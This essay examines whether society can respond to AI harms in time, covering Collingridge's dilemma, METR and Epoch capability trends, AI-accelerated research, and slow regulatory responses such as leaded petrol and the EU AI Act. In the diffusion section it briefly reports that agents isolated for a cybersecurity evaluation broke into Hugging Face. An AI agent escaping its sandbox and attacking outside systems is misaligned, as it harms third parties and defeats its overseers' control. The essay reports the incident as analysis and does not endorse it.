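# Speed and Reversibility in AI Deployment: Whether Society Can Respond in Time

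## The question and the argument behind it

Companies may develop and deploy artificial intelligence (AI) faster than laws, skills and institutions can change to correct its bad effects. A late correction is expensive, and it works only if people can still undo those effects. The debate over speed and reversibility in AI deployment is about how often AI will do lasting harm before anyone can respond, and how to prevent that, whether through institutions that react sooner, slower development, or uses of AI that can be reversed.

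### Early warnings

The mathematician Norbert Wiener stated the problem in 1960 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He disputed the inference that, because nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, people can always step in and change what it does. He pointed to checkers (draughts) programs that adjusted their strategy from the record of past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them.

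Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late. By the time a driver has seen the danger and braked, the car may already have hit the wall. He described human action as feedback action, in which people act, sense the result and adjust. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense the position of his body. An off switch is of similarly little use to someone who does not know that it is time to press it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that where a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", its users had better be quite sure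 that the purpose they gave it is the one they want.

Builders can respond to that warning by getting the purpose right in advance, which is roughly what AI alignment researchers attempt. Or they can keep the action slow enough, or easy enough to undo, that a wrong purpose does limited damage before somebody notices.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. He insisted that a machine is "not a genie", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from the programmer's rules. In comments written two decades later for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them blamed the computer for human failings. The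 two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel cared about where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener, at least in the passages about time, cared about whether anyone finds out soon enough that the purposes were wrong. The owner of the bottle factory, for example, is ruined even though the factory does exactly what he told it to do.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the US military on nuclear weapons, had already asked a similar question about whole societies in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He argued that two centuries of faster machinery had done little to shorten political and economic processes, because human reaction times and habits mostly set their length. Instead, people used faster machinery to do more over a wider territory in the same time, and this expansion absorbed the strain. By 1955 many operations were approaching the size of the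 earth, which left no more room to expand. He already feared that a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

Von Neumann nonetheless dismissed the banning of dangerous technologies as a "pseudosolution". He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related for anyone to keep them apart for long, and estimated that military secrecy could do so for perhaps five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and a world that could build an authority strong enough for that would already have solved its international problems. He recommended instead "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He left open whether people could adjust quickly enough, and his most hopeful point was that humanity had come through similar tests before. But his advice assumes that people have time to see the results of each decision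 before making the next, which they need to do to learn whether it was correct.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why the results so often arrive late. To avoid a harm, people must know about it and be able to change the technology that causes it. Collingridge thought they seldom have the knowledge and the power at the same time. Papers on AI still quote his summary, including *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025): "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

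The philosopher Marvin Croy recounts Collingridge's standard example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, the trouble with leaded petrol or the car's effects on social life. These effects are now well known, but changing the car means changing the many other things that have developed around it. Collingridge called this growing resistance to change "entrenchment". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) points out that he also blamed competition between firms or countries, which directs effort towards improving the current design rather than alternatives, and experts who shield a favoured technology from criticism. Scale made the problem worse, because projects with long lead times, large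 units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure are very expensive to correct if they turn out to be mistakes, even though they may be cheap to run when they succeed.

Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to improve prediction, which Collingridge thought hopeless for a new technology. Decision makers lack even reliable probabilities, so he thought they should expect to be wrong and favor decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can repair quickly and cheaply. In practice this means keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, choosing low fixed costs where nobody knows what a later remedy would cost, and monitoring a technology long after it is established. Collingridge even said that societies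 should avoid decisions they cannot take in steps.

Croy found a flaw in this. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge had ruled out forecasting. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the price of monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy therefore gives up the assumption of total ignorance. Developers can predict some things better than others, and someone planning an electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than the carmakers of 1908. Developers should make sure that at least some of the options they pursue are correctable.

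The historical record is also evidence against the most extreme form of the dilemma, in which nobody could ever control a technology's risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation in industrial democracies and finds considerable success. It gives a favourable assessment even of civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the worst case, although it notes unresolved risks from waste and from the diversion of material to weapons. Knowledge of the risks was poor, but control was unusually easy because there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, engineers built in layers of redundant protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. In some cases of pollution control, regulation lagged for years and then caught up. The article counts these as successes only if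 nature suffered no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime.

### The pacing problem

Many writers conflate Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay on a free-market technology blog, quotes the author Larry Downes's statement of the pacing problem, "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally", and calls the dilemma more or less a restatement of it. *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, likewise cites Collingridge as a source for both ideas. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) separates them and treats slow law as something that makes the dilemma worse. This is the better reading, because either problem can occur without the other. A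 parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to write about cars. Legislators may also understand a harm and have a cheap fix available, yet take six years to enact it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The remedy for slow law is quicker procedures, or "soft law" such as codes and standards that need no statute, while the remedy for Collingridge's dilemma is to make choices that people can reverse. The 2018 essay instead treats the dilemma as an argument for precaution, which would require innovators to prove their products harmless before anyone may use them. It rejects precaution on the grounds that society will adapt and "muddle through". Collingridge himself advised allowing a new technology while keeping the means to back out, which differs from both precaution and muddling through.

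When legislation lags behind a new technology, courts apply existing criminal, contract and tort law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws this lesson from the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released a destructive computer worm in 1988. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, adds that AI, unlike early space travel, mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall within some jurisdiction.

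### What the AI terms mean

*Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies. In these cases, one name covers many activities with different risks, and disputes about the name hinder useful rules. Some narrower terms help avoid this problem.

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, which its developers set by training it on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. People can ask a model one question at a time, or they can connect it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor and give it a whole task. An agent is an AI system that carries out such a task over many steps with little human direction. Agents raise Wiener's problem directly because they do much of their work while nobody is watching.

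Development is the research, training and testing that produce a model. Deployment means putting an AI system into use, either among the public or inside the company that built it, so a model can have effects well before its public release. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and households after it becomes available. These processes can run at very different speeds. A company can offer a new model to millions of people in a day, while a hospital may need years to reorganise its work around one.

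Feedback is information about a change's effects that leads someone or some natural process to correct or reinforce the change. Wiener's patient lacks correcting feedback. Recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then build still more capable ones, would be an example of reinforcing feedback.

### The argument in four premises

Response capacity is the ability of people and institutions to detect, understand, decide on and correct a problem. The case for alarm about the speed of AI says that this capacity is falling behind, and it rests on four premises:

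1. AI changes faster than people notice and correct its harms.
2. Some of its effects cannot be undone.
3. People cannot raise their response capacity fast enough.
4. Developers and governments will not slow the pace.

The conclusion is that humanity is accelerating past its capacity to respond.

Much of this argument updates Wiener and von Neumann. The mismatch of speeds and the irrevocable action come from Wiener. Von Neumann asked whether societies could adjust "with the necessary speed", and he doubted that anyone would heed a call for restraint. The argument needs all four premises. If AI merely outran correction, people would suffer harms for a while and then repair them, as they did with much air pollution. If the effects are permanent, a late response can't repair them. Society could still respond in time by speeding up its institutions or slowing the technology, but the last two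 premises rule out those options.

The argument does not yet show that the effects that outrun correction are the same effects that nobody can undo. If every fast-moving harm from AI were repairable, and every permanent one slow and closely watched, the first two premises would both be true but the conclusion would not follow. The terms "cannot be undone" and "humanity" also need care. The first may mean physically impossible to undo or merely too expensive for anyone to attempt. On the second, *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that the trouble with saying "we" about AI is that those who hold power over it hold different kinds of power and may have little incentive to use them towards a common end. A society can have the capacity to respond, in the sense that somebody in it could act, and still not respond.

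Those who want AI to move quickly counter that delay also does permanent harm. If an AI system would have helped find a treatment two years sooner, delaying it means that patients die whom the treatment could have saved. Croy used the search for an AIDS cure to make the same point against Collingridge, arguing that when a problem is pressing, a less flexible approach can be at least as reasonable as a more flexible one. Von Neumann's observation that useful and dangerous techniques are often the same also supports this argument, since restricting a dangerous technique means losing some of its benefits.

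Delay here means delay in building or using the technology, not in making rules for it. On rules, the *California Report* warns that the opportunity to set up effective governance may not stay open indefinitely. The rival claim is compatible with all four premises, since someone could accept them and still favour speed on the ground that the losses from waiting would be larger and just as permanent.

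## How fast AI is advancing and spreading

The argument's first premise is that AI changes faster than people notice and correct its harms. Assessing this requires measuring how fast AI changes. Writers often conflate three speeds: how quickly the best models become more capable, how much AI speeds up the research behind the next models, and how quickly people and organisations start using AI.

### Capability

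The most widely quoted measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed with a given reliability. Length here means the time a human expert needs, however long the agent takes. METR has people complete over a hundred software tasks and times them. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time *t*:

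$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

The numbers *a* and *b* differ from model to model. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses one half, is $e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $4^{1/b}$, so when *b* is 1, it is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

Across models released from 2019 to 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. More recently it has doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives examples in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could manage software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of twelve hours. METR's estimates do not seem to depend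 on one set of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January and remeasured 14 models, the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error.

A twelve-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at half of the software tasks that take a person twelve hours, not that it can do any twelve-hour job. Work that passes an automatic test may also not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, reports that maintainers of real software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark (a standard set of test problems).

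The measure is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

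Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, tries to overcome the limits of any one test by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the results, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous high. The top-ranked model also changes more often than it used to. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no later model had held it for much more than three months.

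The statistical model sets the size of a point on the index, and a point doesn't correspond to a unit of anything outside it, so we can't assume that a rise from 160 to 170 matters as much as one from 130 to 140. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from Epoch's own office to six models, including the two with the highest scores on the index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

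Pretraining loss comes from an earlier stage of a model's development. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Raschka (2026) explains how to compute the loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A tester gives the model the words "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to the true next word, "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a large body of unseen text, and lower is better.

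AI laboratories usually keep their models' pretraining loss secret. OpenAI published its record in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the loss as a shared measure for the industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models, tested on code that OpenAI had held back from training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, some seven times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code therefore rose by about 2% a year at first, and by about 17% a year after February 2026.

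That is a striking break, but the loss leaves out everything after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, a difference that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes largely to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer released his own company's loss curve, notes the same limitation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Every other measure showed rapid progress over those years, and a series that missed it may well exaggerate the change in 2026.

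*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation for the break. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The commenter does not claim to know this, only that other explanations should have to improve on it. It fits the timing well, and it implies that the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

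### AI's part in AI research

If AI helps build better AI, today's pace of progress is a poor guide to next year's. The fullest public data on this come from Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

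Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, which the company also thinks is too high. Part of the reason is that the work AI does not speed up limits the overall gain, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of a project eight times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3 of the original time, so it goes 3.3 times faster. Human review of code has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic. In one of the METR notes, Thomas Kwa works from the eightfold figure under standard economic assumptions and concludes that coding agents plausibly more than double an individual Anthropic researcher's output.

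Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The company warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is and should not be read as a speed-up of real training runs. The comparison between models is more informative because the test stayed the same, and the result rose about seventeenfold in under a year.

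All of this evidence is about carrying out experiments that somebody else has chosen, and the evidence on choosing them is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had chosen badly. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

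*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this kind of judgment against outside experts. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and the efficiency of the best models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. METR, by contrast, found that no AI-designed evaluation was useful. The most likely explanation for the difference is that *TasteVal* gave models a research problem and had them find a good way to solve it, whereas METR asked them to come up with something worth doing.

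A direct comparison of researchers with and without AI would be better evidence than any of these, but METR (2026) considers it very difficult to run accurately. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a partial substitute, a pilot that randomly assigned participants either the newer Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Changing the model alone therefore produced a 1.8-times speed-up, but the pilot tested only one task, and it was the well-defined kind at which AI does best.

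Outside critics were less impressed by the June data. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all boarding a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. The magazine noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before. This commercial motive is a good reason to want outside checks on the figures, though it doesn't make them false. Giansiracusa's objection is more fundamental, because a company can produce much more code without producing better models any sooner.

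METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks inside the company, found that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-specified tasks than before. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. But it had no decisive evidence on the cause, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. Readers cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found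 most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out step by step that if AI really has doubled the pace, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. (If computing power used to supply a third of progress, for example, the other two thirds must grow 2.5-fold.) Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.
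2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the rate of discovery follows the square root of their product, a rise in labour alone has to be the square of the desired gain, which means 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, maybe 10 times the original amount.

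Informal polls at Anthropic produced estimates as high as 12 times. Cotra takes the match as surprisingly good support, while METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had not thought hard about their answers. The calculation's result depends on the starting speed-up. If that is 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give a labour gain of roughly 2.5 to 3 times.

### Diffusion

More than a billion people now use AI, but unevenly and often lightly. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found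 that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on this gap in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations. Each stage has its own pace, and the effects on society arrive only at the last. Adoption is slow because firms have to redesign jobs, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and learn where the system fails. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt factories around the new power source and reorganised the work inside them.

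Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and they think it should be. They describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but badly in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already spotted. Slow adoption gives people time to find such errors while few patients are exposed to them. If they are right, the transformation will take decades regardless of progress in the laboratories, and the first premise fails for most of the economy.

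The 2026 evidence supports a good part of this theory. Capability scores have risen steeply while the share of companies that see an effect on profits has stayed flat, as the theory predicts. METR's November results also fit. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America, that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he called for much more work before anyone draws conclusions.

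But the argument assumes that an effect has to pass through many cautious adopters, and some effects don't. An attacker needs only one capable model, and the victims need not have adopted AI at all. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's restricted use, defenders used it to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the bottleneck in cyber defence has moved from finding such flaws to patching them. Patching is also a form of adoption, and thousands of organisations do it at their own pace, so in this field slow adoption delays fixes more than it delays attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. Anthropic used Mythos this way, but finding a flaw protects only the organisations that install the fix.

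AI may carry out an attack even if no attacker has adopted it for that purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 agents had taken part. The break-in happened during testing, before the usual delays in adoption could slow it.

The AI laboratories are the other exception, because the developer is also the customer, can change its own working practices, and needs no outside approval to use a model on its own code. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few per cent to over 80% in about fifteen months. Coding activity is growing quickly across software in general, too. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's code, recorded about one billion code changes in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026.

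Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and still argue that faster research has to pass through slow institutions before most people feel its effects. Anthropic largely agrees, conceding in its article that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. They disagree about which effects matter most. We can expect slow adoption to give society time to respond to changes in jobs or medicine, but we cannot count on it to delay cyberattacks or a loss of control over AI research.

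### Speed and acceleration

Fast exponential growth is easy to mistake for acceleration. If the time horizon doubles every four months, each doubling adds more hours than the last, so a graph in hours curves upwards. But the proportional growth rate is constant, and a forecaster who knows it can say roughly what a two-year delay will mean. Growth accelerates in the more worrying sense when the doubling time shortens, which makes such forecasts too low. On a logarithmic scale, this appears as an upward bend in the straight line of steady exponential growth.

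Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. Three measures had accelerated: the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, based on a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a straight line. For the other three, the best fit used a separate line for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. These models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. All three measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

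That pattern suggests that growth sped up once, in 2024, rather than accelerating continuously. The three Claude models are consistent with this, though three data points are weak evidence. The increase from four minutes to an hour and a half is about four and a half doublings in a year, while the increase from an hour and a half to twelve hours is three.

The main dispute is whether progress accelerated again in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of comments, splits the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and each company's trend looks linear before and after its change. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be advancing four times as fast as it originally did, but it isn't. METR's doubling at Anthropic may therefore reflect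 the arrival of reasoning models a year late. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are consistent with a one-off step, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The public evidence favors nostalgebraist's view. An increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small relative to METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, and the drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included is what one would expect if Anthropic were partly catching up. The redacted evidence may be stronger, as METR implies. The difference matters a great deal for anyone trying to keep up, because a single doubling leaves a faster but predictable trend, whereas Cotra calculates that compounding acceleration, if simply extrapolated, would lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within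 a year. The sevenfold break in OpenAI's loss cannot settle the question, because it covers less than a year at one company and gw's catch-up explanation could also account for it.

Outside software, the adoption figures show no similar acceleration. In the Census data, use at work is rising gradually, and the share of companies that report an effect on profit is not rising.

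## How long institutions take to notice and correct harm

Rapid change outruns correction only if harms build up faster than people can fix them. The first premise therefore depends on response time as well as on the speed of AI. Response time is the time from the start of a harm to the moment a correction takes effect, and it has five steps:

1. Detect: someone notices a sign of the harm.
2. Understand: people work out what causes it and how serious it is.
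3. Decide: someone with the authority to act chooses a correction.
4. Act: people carry the correction out, for example by writing detailed rules, replacing equipment or switching something off.
5. Take effect: the harm stops or shrinks.

When the steps follow one another, the slowest one accounts for most of the total time. A parliament that votes in a month instead of a year saves little time if scientists have already argued about the evidence for fifty years. Steps can overlap, as when governments act on a suspicion while research continues. If the first correction doesn't address the cause, people have to go through the steps again.

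### Lead, asbestos and ozone

The European Environment Agency (EEA) collected more than thirty case studies of slow responses in the two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013). One study in the second volume, Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, follows leaded petrol from 1925 to 2005. Refiners added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and American drivers could buy it from 1923. The harm was detected in less than two years, when workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. New York City banned the fuel, and production stopped for more than nine months. At a one-day hearing in 1925, many experts warned that leaded petrol would damage public health. A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, though it cautioned that wider use might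 cause problems it had been unable to observe. Sales resumed, and about 90% of US petrol contained lead from 1930 to 1976, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005).

Almost all of the lost half-century went into understanding the harm and deciding what to do. Kovarik blames the industry for ignoring early warnings and paying scientists who were willing to support it. Even then, the main reason for the change was catalytic converters, not health. Carmakers needed them to comply with the 1970 Clean Air Act, and lead ruins the platinum in them, as the Oxford Lead Symposium recounts. The Environmental Protection Agency later restricted lead on health grounds too, and industry fought the rules in court. The last step, reducing people's exposure, was quick. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal, reports that average blood-lead levels in US surveys from 1976 onwards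 fell closely in step with the use of leaded petrol.

The harm from asbestos took longer both to notice and to correct. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. Britain began to regulate the dust in factories in 1931, after doctors had established that it scarred workers' lungs. Researchers showed in 1955 that asbestos workers also had a high rate of lung cancer, and in 1960 they linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer also found in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Because mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, it was still killing more than 2,000 people a year in Britain twenty years after the ban.

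Scientists warned about damage to the ozone layer before anyone had observed it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most spray cans that used them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station was thinning drastically every spring. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the processing software had marked them as suspect and nobody had yet published them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while researchers were still establishing that chlorine from these gases had caused the hole.

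The treaty at first required countries only to halve their use of the main gases. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, and by 1992 governments had tightened it twice and turned it into a full phase-out. The treaty came thirteen years after the warning, which is fast compared with the response to lead and asbestos. But the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades. A 2022 assessment for the UN projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, 79 years after the treaty.

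Faster political action would have had very different effects in each case. An earlier ban on leaded petrol would have lowered people's exposure almost at once. Waiting for the full damage from asbestos and ozone depletion to appear committed the world to decades more of it. Some AI harms resemble those of lead, since a company can withdraw a faulty model from its own service within days of deciding to. For these harms, nearly all the avoidable delay occurs in the first four steps.

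The EEA chose its cases because the early warnings had proved right and people had been slow to heed them, so the cases show how long a response can take rather than how long it usually takes. The *UCLA Law Review* article found that environmental regulators have also had many successes.

### The AI Act and the evidence dilemma

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. The Act entered into force in August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. Its strictest duties for permitted systems cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus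 has postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). One reason was that the technical standards for compliance were not ready.

The decision took 39 months, and carrying it out will take at least another 40. At METR's recent four-month doubling time, the length of tasks that AI agents can manage would grow sixteenfold during the 16-month postponement alone. The comparison is rough because many high-risk systems are simple programs that score job applicants or borrowers and do not change as fast as frontier models.

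The same legislators passed the Omnibus much faster, in about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. It included a new ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban was a narrow rule against a harm that almost everyone recognised, whereas the original Act had to define and rank the risks of an entire technology.

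Ranking risks is slow partly because evidence about them emerges slowly and is hard to assess, while AI systems improve quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report's own schedule illustrates the difficulty. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, and METR's time horizon doubles two or three times in an interval that long.

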